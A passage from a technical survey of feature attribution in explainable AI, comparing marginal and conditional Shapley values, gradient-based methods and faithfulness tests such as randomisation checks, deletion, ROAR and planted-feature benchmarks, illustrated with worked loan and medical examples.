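The two columns differ in the row for x₂, where only the tax record is known. The marginal method draws a declared income at random, for an average of 0. The conditional method uses a declared income of 1, because given the tax record it must also be 1. Under the marginal method, adding x₁ always raises the output by 1 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under the conditional method, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

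Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with features of mean 0. When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional values are both (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, their conditional values become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8 these are 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal values are still 2 and 3.

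### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which variant is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but often computed it with marginal ones, as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong. They reason that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so the effect of one input should be measured by changing it and holding the others fixed. In the example with the duplicated income, changing the tax record in the program does not affect the output, so its attribution should be zero. In their view, this holds even if declared income and tax records could never differ in the real world, because only the program's inputs are being changed.

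Sundararajan and Najmi also object to giving credit to unused features. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while Shapley values with a baseline gave them zero. They worry particularly about fairness audits, where a conditional attribution could make a lender's model appear to use a forbidden feature that the lender had left out.

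The argument for conditional values is that the marginal method creates impossible inputs. In the duplicated-income example, it gives the model applicants whose declared income differs from their tax record, though the data contains no such person. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance because the model was not trained on them. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the marginal approach puts too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

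Suppose three models compute an applicant's score as x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, all three give identical scores to every real applicant. Conditional Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three models, while marginal values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10). Someone who cares only about the scores of real applicants has no reason to distinguish the models, and would find an attribution of −10 misleading. But the differences matter to someone who wants to know what happens if an applicant lies about her income. If she raises her declared income (x₁) by 1 and her tax record (x₂) stays the same, her score rises by 1, 0 or 11, depending on the model.

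Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the use. They recommend marginal values for someone who wants an explanation that is "true to the model", such as a loan applicant, and conditional values for someone who wants one that is "true to the data", such as a biologist. They tested both cases.

For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with the average, one by one, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to the average. The test therefore shows that marginal values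 measure this particular effect, but not that applicants would find them more useful.

The biology test used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The researchers fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers used an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The biologist may therefore do better to fit a different model than to use a different explanation method.

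Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model uses, such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the same behaviour as a source of false accusations. Both points are fair, because a conditional attribution can reveal that a forbidden feature is related to the scores but cannot show that the model uses it. An auditor who needs to know whether the lender broke a rule against using the feature should rely on marginal values or check the model's list of inputs.

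### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of why methods conflict. They show that eight methods can all be described as fitting a simple formula g to the model f near an input x₀:

g\* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

G is the set of allowed formulas, which are linear here. ξ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution Z that defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g fits f. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss.

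| Method | How it alters the input | What has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise with a width approaching 0 | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor approaching 1 | Gradients |
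| LIME | Sets random features to 0, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to 0, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to 0 | Outputs |

This account helps to explain why two pairs of methods consistently matched in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as its neighbourhood shrinks, and integrated gradients becomes the gradient multiplied by the input. The methods in each pair need not match for every model, though. For our loan applicant, SmoothGrad with a width of 1 gives (0.62, 0.6), while the gradient gives (0, 0.6).

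Han and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence is "mostly by definition" for LIME and KernelSHAP, since both already fit a linear formula to altered inputs. They also note that LIME's formula takes on/off values even when the model takes continuous ones, which does not meet their definition of function approximation.

#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. They first define how far the model is from the nearest simple formula, judged by each formula's worst error:

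d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of the loss between f and g at x )

Suppose an explanation has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood. By the theorem, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G), however small ε is.

For the loan model, we let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1 and use the absolute error as the loss. The best linear formula is 0.25 + x₁ + 0.6x₂, which is wrong by 0.25 at incomes of £0, £20,000 and £40,000, so d(f, G) = 0.25. The gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to the formula 1 + 0.6x₂, which is exact for every income above £20,000 but gives someone with no income and no savings a score of 1 instead of 0. This error of 1 is the formula's largest, and the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.25 somewhere.

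The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Han and colleagues prove it by finding the input where the explanation does worst and choosing a neighbourhood that contains it. This shows that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that anyone would use it or that two methods will conflict on a typical input. For a linear model, d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof does not establish Elangovan and Ting's conclusion that the choice of method inevitably introduces bias. It does imply that a claim to have the best explanation is incomplete unless it specifies a neighbourhood.

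#### Advice on choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose that when a model is itself a linear formula, an explanation method should at least return that formula. For continuous features such as income, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so. Integrated gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous features, or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For features with several separate levels, they find none of the eight methods suitable and advise designing a new one.

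On/off methods can be misleading for continuous features. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. A method that explains the output at x = 1 by only switching the feature between those two values gives it no importance, although the output rises to 1 at x = 0.5.

The rest of the advice is more debatable, because multiplying a weight by a value correctly answers a reasonable question. If our applicant had savings of £20,000, integrated gradients would give savings 1.2, which is what they add to her score. The modified version would give 0.6, the rate per £10,000. Han and colleagues count 1.2 as a failure because they want explanations to recover the model's formula, but an applicant who asks how much her savings helped her would want 1.2. Their test is useful for catching methods that get simple models wrong, but it also favours explanations that recover the formula,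 and the user may instead want to know how much each input added to the score.

Their experiments show that the results of faithfulness tests also depend on the neighbourhood. They trained a neural network on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy from 20 features, and explained 100 of its outputs with seven of the methods. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. If the ranking is faithful, the output should barely change. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Each group did best on the kind of change it uses to produce its explanations, so a developer could make either group look more faithful by choosing the test.

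#### Later extensions and gaps

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers use the same techniques to attribute a model's output to input features, training examples, or parts inside the model. For instance, one can retrain a model on many subsets of its data and fit a linear formula that predicts its output from the examples included, much as LIME does with words. This shows how widely these choices arise, but not which choice is right.

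*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) covers more methods by listing five choices that can differ between them: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity passes back through the network in methods such as LRP. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report these choices with their results. They also claim that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually poorly posed. That is true of the gradient and the Shapley values for our loan applicant, but once a researcher has reported all the choices, the attribution has a definite value and the researcher can get it wrong.

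Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that many types of explanation that cover only a single input reveal little about a model unless one already knows that the model is simple.

Han and colleagues list several popular methods that their account does not fit, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. The account therefore cannot explain why Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked the stability of X-ray networks differently. Elangovan and Ting attribute that conflict to the methods' different computational objectives and rule out imprecise measurement. Their explanation is plausible but harder to check than the loan example, because nobody has stated plainly which question each map is supposed to answer. Guided backpropagation has a worse problem, since its maps can depend more on edges in the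 picture than on what the model has learned.

### Conflicts that remain after fixing the question

Many conflicts disappear once people agree on which question to ask. If the question is what separates the applicant from someone with nothing, the gradient no longer applies, and Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (1, 0.6). These two methods always agree when a model adds up separate effects of its features. Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree when the features are independent.

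Methods that answer different questions can also give similar results. For smooth models, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a broad class of attributions equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The class covers attributions that add up to the change in output, give nothing to unused features, and combine correctly when two models are added. These attributions are therefore likely to agree closely if the model is almost linear between the baseline and the input. The approximation can fail, as in the income cap example, where gradient × input assigns 0 to income and integrated gradients assigns it 1.

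When methods still conflict after the quantity they measure has been defined exactly, the cause is estimation error. Integrated gradients, for example, usually approximates its average from a limited number of points along the path. If a program uses five points in the loan model, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way, only two fall below the income cap, so income gets 0.8 instead of 1. This error is easy to catch because the attributions should add up to the score of 1.6 but add up to only 1.4. With 101 evenly spaced points, income gets 0.99.

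LIME has no such built-in check, so users have to rerun it with other seeds or set aside altered copies to test the fit. Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that sets copies aside, and they warn that LIME's formula can overfit a small sample. Sampling noise played little part in the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured, so most of them probably come from differences in definition.

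Conditional Shapley values are the hardest to estimate because they require learning from data how the features depend on each other. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the estimates needed more samples to settle as the correlation between features grew. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a more basic problem. If nobody else in the data shares the applicant's exact income or her exact savings, knowing either one leaves only her own record as a match, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model computes.

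The usual remedy for sparse data is to include people with similar values, but the analyst must then choose how similar they have to be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as matching if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and the two thresholds produced different attributions for the same diabetes model. Here, two analysts can agree on the model, the patient and the definition and still get different results, because the data are too sparse to determine a single answer.

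## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A developer usually can't check an attribution directly, because she doesn't already know which features her model relies on. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They randomize the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, delete the highlighted features and see whether the output changes, or train a model on altered data so that they know in advance which features it must rely on. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used image classifiers of that period, but the problems they exposed still shape how researchers evaluate explanations.

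### What faithfulness means

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that defining faithfulness as a match between an explanation and what the model computes isn't enough, because an attribution doesn't make a definite claim. If an attribution gives income 1 and savings 0.6, a reader could take the numbers as a prediction of how the model's score would fall if each were removed, as a ranking, or as a claim that income alone is enough for a high score. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

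Suppose a lender scores applicants by the higher of two credit ratings, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). An applicant with ratings (1, 1) scores 1. Setting either rating alone to 0 leaves her score at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) are (½, ½).

One existing measure, called infidelity, checks whether attributions predict what happens when features change. In this example it comes to

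infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted features' attributions − drop in the output)²

and lower is better. The table compares the Shapley values with an explanation that gives both ratings zero.

| Deletions in the test | Infidelity of (½, ½) | Infidelity of (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rating at a time | 0.25 | 0 |
| First rating, second rating or both, equally often | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If the test deletes one rating at a time, the explanation that gives both ratings zero gets a perfect result, even though the score depends only on those two ratings. If the test also deletes both together, the Shapley values do better. Anyone claiming that an explanation is faithful therefore has to specify which changes the test makes to the input, as well as what it measures.

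### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the attribution maps with the original ones.

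When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the plain gradient's map changed, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

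In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned what a zero looks like. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures much like some attribution maps. A map that outlines the object can therefore look right to a person without depending on the model.

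#### Why some methods ignore later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in many other methods that pass relevance backwards by modified rules, and explained much of it mathematically. Their main case is a rule used by one variant of LRP. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions, ignoring the negative ones. Each layer's step is then a matrix of non-negative shares, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

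A small invented network with two units in each layer shows what goes wrong. At each step back, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. In the top layer, the first unit stands for "cat" and the second for "dog", so an explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit.

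| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the relevance again, so the starting point matters less and less. After five layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, their product approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers decide which label the network gives, but they can then change only the overall scale of the relevance map.

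Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured the effect by comparing each method's maps for the correct label with its maps for a randomly chosen one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored very close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Some backward-passing methods avoid this flaw, including LRP's basic rule, which keeps negative contributions, and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. They also confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation does ignore the later layers, but the original experiment made it look less dependent on the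 network than it is.

#### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Their first reason is that it rewards noise. A standard index of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and the maps would count as very different. The method would get an excellent score without explaining anything. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

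Their second reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake out whatever the later layers do. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 labels after the researchers randomised a layer were clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

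Binder and colleagues then compared methods by replacing the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and recording how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This reversed their order in the randomisation test.

The argument about noise is convincing, so a lower similarity score is not evidence of a better method. But the reply doesn't answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism of certain LRP variants. They compared maps for two labels without changing the network, so incomplete randomisation cannot explain why the maps were the same. The blurring result may not contradict them either. Sixt and colleagues point out that common image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a map that outlines the object could do well whichever label it was meant to explain.

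The choice of images also matters in the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave visibly different maps for an untrained network than for a trained one, so both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomises the weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposed that modified backpropagation methods show which input information the network uses, and that people misread the values as importance scores.

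Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling a model should affect its explanation. They recommend using this test only to check whether there is any effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

### Deleting features

Deletion tests change the input rather than the model. The tester replaces features with an uninformative value, one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the output falls. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early.

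The lender who uses the better of two ratings is a problem for this test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that whichever of two interchangeable features is deleted first appears useless, because the output doesn't change until the second is deleted too. Suppose the lender adds a bonus for a third feature, so that the score is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃, and the applicant has 1 for all three. A test that stops after one deletion favours an explanation that ranks x₃ first, since deleting x₃ lowers the score by 0.1 and deleting either rating lowers it by 0. A test that deletes all three in turn and averages the drops from the original score gives 0.70 for the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and 0.43 for the order x₃, x₁, x₂. Continuing the deletions helps here, but only because the better ranking puts both ratings ahead of x₃.

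Deletion scores can also reward a method for highlighting suppressor variables, because a model predicts less well without them.

#### Unnatural inputs and retraining

If a model's accuracy falls when many of a photograph's pixels are painted over, the reason may be that the missing pixels mattered or that the model wasn't trained on such pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with a constant colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because it hadn't been trained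 on pictures like them.

Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), includes this retraining in the test. For each explanation method, they removed the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks from scratch, and averaged their accuracy. If a ranking is good, the new networks should be inaccurate, because the informative pixels were removed first. By this standard, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies, did much better.

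A test with a known answer supports the case for retraining. The researchers generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and used a deliberately wrong ranking that put the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held up until all 12 useless features were gone.

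But ROAR evaluates an explanation of one model by training another model. Suppose a lender's data contain two copies of an applicant's income, and the model uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first copy highest. When ROAR removes that copy, the new model learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they hope to catch this by removing features in stages. That doesn't help when a correct explanation ranks the unused copy last, because new models can use that copy until the final stage.

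#### A bias towards blurred maps

ROAR also depends on the shape of the area removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of deleting pixels from photographs of birds. One removed scattered pixels at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither used any information about a model.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
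| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but can't recover a bird's head covered by a rectangle. A method whose maps form solid patches therefore has an advantage. Song and colleagues tested this by smoothing attribution maps with two standard image filters, which add no information about the model. One filter improved ROAR scores in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. For ROAD, a later test meant to reduce ROAR's distortions, the figures were 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR result.

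The researchers also prove that a useless explanation can score better than an informative one. Suppose two features are coin flips and the label equals the first. An explanation method names one of the two as important to the model, and the test deletes that feature. Whenever the method names the second feature, the label remains perfectly predictable. A fixed rule that always names the first feature contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because deleting the first feature always makes the label unpredictable.

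Smoothing can make a map match the areas the model uses more accurately by averaging out noise, even though it adds no information. The comparison of pixels and rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because there was no noise to remove in either case.

### Scores that rank explanations in opposite orders

Two widely used tests of explanations for text classifiers measure how much the model's output falls when words are removed from the text. Sufficiency keeps only the words that the explanation highlights, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness removes those words, so a large fall is good. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and infidelity can each contradict the others about which of two explanations is better.

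A variation on the lender's formula shows how. Let the score be 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃, which is 0.9 when every feature is 1.

| Highlighted feature | Score with only that feature | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculations are both correct, but they rank x₁ differently. It is the better explanation by sufficiency because it preserves most of the score by itself, but the worse one by comprehensiveness because x₂ can replace it.

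The proof shows only that reversals are possible. As evidence that they occur in practice, Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues. In those experiments, popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that one score ranked highest often ranked lowest on another. Some scores also changed a great deal with settings their inventors had not documented.

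The disagreement extends to newer uses of attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set. The researchers changed each feature's activity and compared the effects with the attributions. For a linear classifier, SHAP correlated modestly with the features' importance (0.26) but hardly at all with the direction of their effects (−0.05). The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. A developer could therefore report that SHAP passed or failed on the same features, depending on which correlation they used.

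### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model that has to use a feature they planted. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class isn't enough, because the model might ignore the watermark and recognise the object.

Zhou and colleagues solved this by first changing labels at random. In a task with two bird species, they kept each photograph's label with probability r and switched it otherwise. A model that uses only the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label. They then altered every photograph that now had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others unchanged. A model that reaches 95% accuracy on these photographs must be using the watermark, because it is extremely unlikely to do so by luck.

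The correct attribution area covers every place where an alteration could appear, even in pictures without one. For example, if watermarks occur only on positive pictures, a model can classify a picture as negative because the corner where the watermark would be is empty, and an attribution to that corner would be correct.

#### Results for images and text

The researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species, with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, added noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers computed the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the altered area. That share should have been close to 100%.

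None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would score 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the output. Attribution to the altered area should have risen as the networks came to rely more on the alterations during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

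The altered area might be easier for a person to see than the 69% implies, because the average pixel inside it received about three times as much attribution as the average pixel outside. Many small values spread over the rest of the picture can lower the score a lot while leaving the area easy to see. Testing whether people notice such areas requires experiments with people.

Zhou and colleagues also raised r so that the birds again carried some information. They used Shapley values to calculate the share of a perfect classifier's accuracy that should be attributed to the alteration. Accuracy is 0.5 from guessing, 1 from the alteration alone, and at most r from the bird alone. Averaged over the two orders in which the bird and the alteration can be added, the alteration adds at least ½(0.5 + 1 − r). Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r, or at least 70% when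 r = 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its attributions fell as r rose, as expected, only for watermarks and not for the other alterations. Part of the gap may arise because this calculation divides up accuracy over many pictures, while SHAP divides up the output for one.

For text, the researchers assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, so they must have relied on the articles. Attention weights set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a sentence, and many people read them as explanations. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words, so anyone looking at the weights would probably have missed the networks' reliance on articles.

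Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better, and most selected almost exactly the right articles. In a harder version, where only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, some of these models missed informative articles and selected identical-looking uninformative ones.

#### Checking the planted answer

A benchmark for explanations is reliable only if it is right about which features the model uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models for which they expected a feature to matter more to one than to the other. Zhou and colleagues object to Yang and Kim's assumption that a model trained to recognise backgrounds would also rely on a foreground object that matched the label, since the model could use the background alone. They found a similar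 problem in a 2020 dataset by Adebayo and others, in which dogs and birds each had their own type of background. The dataset's designers treated the background as the correct answer, but a model trained on the data could classify the pictures accurately from the animal alone, so an attribution to the animal might have been right.

FunnyBirds, a benchmark that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, uses computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings. Removing a part produces a clean picture of a bird without it instead of a bird with a grey patch, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs. The researchers estimate each part's importance from how the model's output changes when they remove it, and compare explanations with those estimates. However, if either the beak or the wings would be enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing,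 as with the lender's two ratings.

Other benchmarks use no natural data. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings to guarantee that the reference answer is valid. The paper acknowledges that these settings may look primitive beside real data, and recommends them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests, which programmers use to check small pieces of code, to attribution methods.

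### From planted features to natural data

A method's failure to find a planted feature is more informative than its success. A watermark that alone determines the label is a simple case, so a developer has little reason to trust a method that misses it to explain a natural model that combines hundreds of weaker cues. A method that finds the watermark may still miss subtler cues. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, making an alteration more visible consistently helped only SHAP with watermarks. Because the effect depended on the type of alteration, success with one artefact may not extend to another.

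A method that fails on networks trained on random labels might do better on networks that have learned to recognise birds, because the two kinds of network may work differently. Researchers can't check this directly on natural data, where the correct attribution is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that a developer do a dry run before explaining her real model. She would train a similar model on her own data with a planted feature and check that her chosen explanation method finds it. A hospital worried about scanner labels on X-rays would plant a similar label, since results from a benchmark of bird images may not carry over to X-rays. The dry run can only cover artefacts that someone has thought of, but explanations are most useful for finding unexpected ones.

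### What recent evaluations recommend

Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely stopped looking for one best score. According to *XAI-Units*, existing scores give a rough guide to how methods compare, but in most cases they cannot establish how good any method is. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different tests and report where the results disagree. That would make it harder to publish only the flattering result, but a developer with two conflicting scores would still have no reason to prefer one.

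Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing scores can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that people should justify these choices by what the explanation is for. For example, sufficiency is the natural test for a doctor who wants to know whether the highlighted tissue is enough to produce a diagnosis, while comprehensiveness is the natural test of whether the diagnosis would stay the same without that tissue.

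American lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues work out which test of faithfulness this procedure implicitly passes. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with those of the approved profile and measures how far her predicted risk falls. The procedure selects the set of reasons for which the fall in risk correlates most strongly with the number of named factors replaced.

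The law supports some of these choices, such as judging the reasons by the model itself, because the official guidance says the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The guidance leaves other choices open, giving two example methods but requiring neither. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. An applicant whose savings are low compared with people who just passed, but normal among all applicants, could get different reasons from the two methods. A test based on one method would then mark down the reasons produced by the other.

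All of these tests assume that the explanation comes from someone trying to get it right, but people can also deliberately manipulate a model or its explanations to mislead.

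## When the explanation fits the model but misleads about the data

An explanation that passes faithfulness tests can still lead a reader to a false conclusion about the data. A common cause is a suppressor variable, which improves predictions only by cancelling noise in another feature, as age does in the earlier blood pressure example.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that suppressors are widespread in real data. For example, lighting can be a suppressor in photographs. It doesn't reveal which object is in the picture, but a model can estimate the lighting from the background and use that estimate to correct the object's brightness.

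### How an uninformative feature improves predictions

Haufe and colleagues use a small mathematical example, which is easier to follow if x₁ is a patient's blood pressure and x₂ her age, both measured from the average in suitable units. Let y be 1 for patients who have the disease and −1 for those who don't, with equal numbers of each. Then

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise that doesn't depend on the disease. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because blood pressure tends to rise with age.

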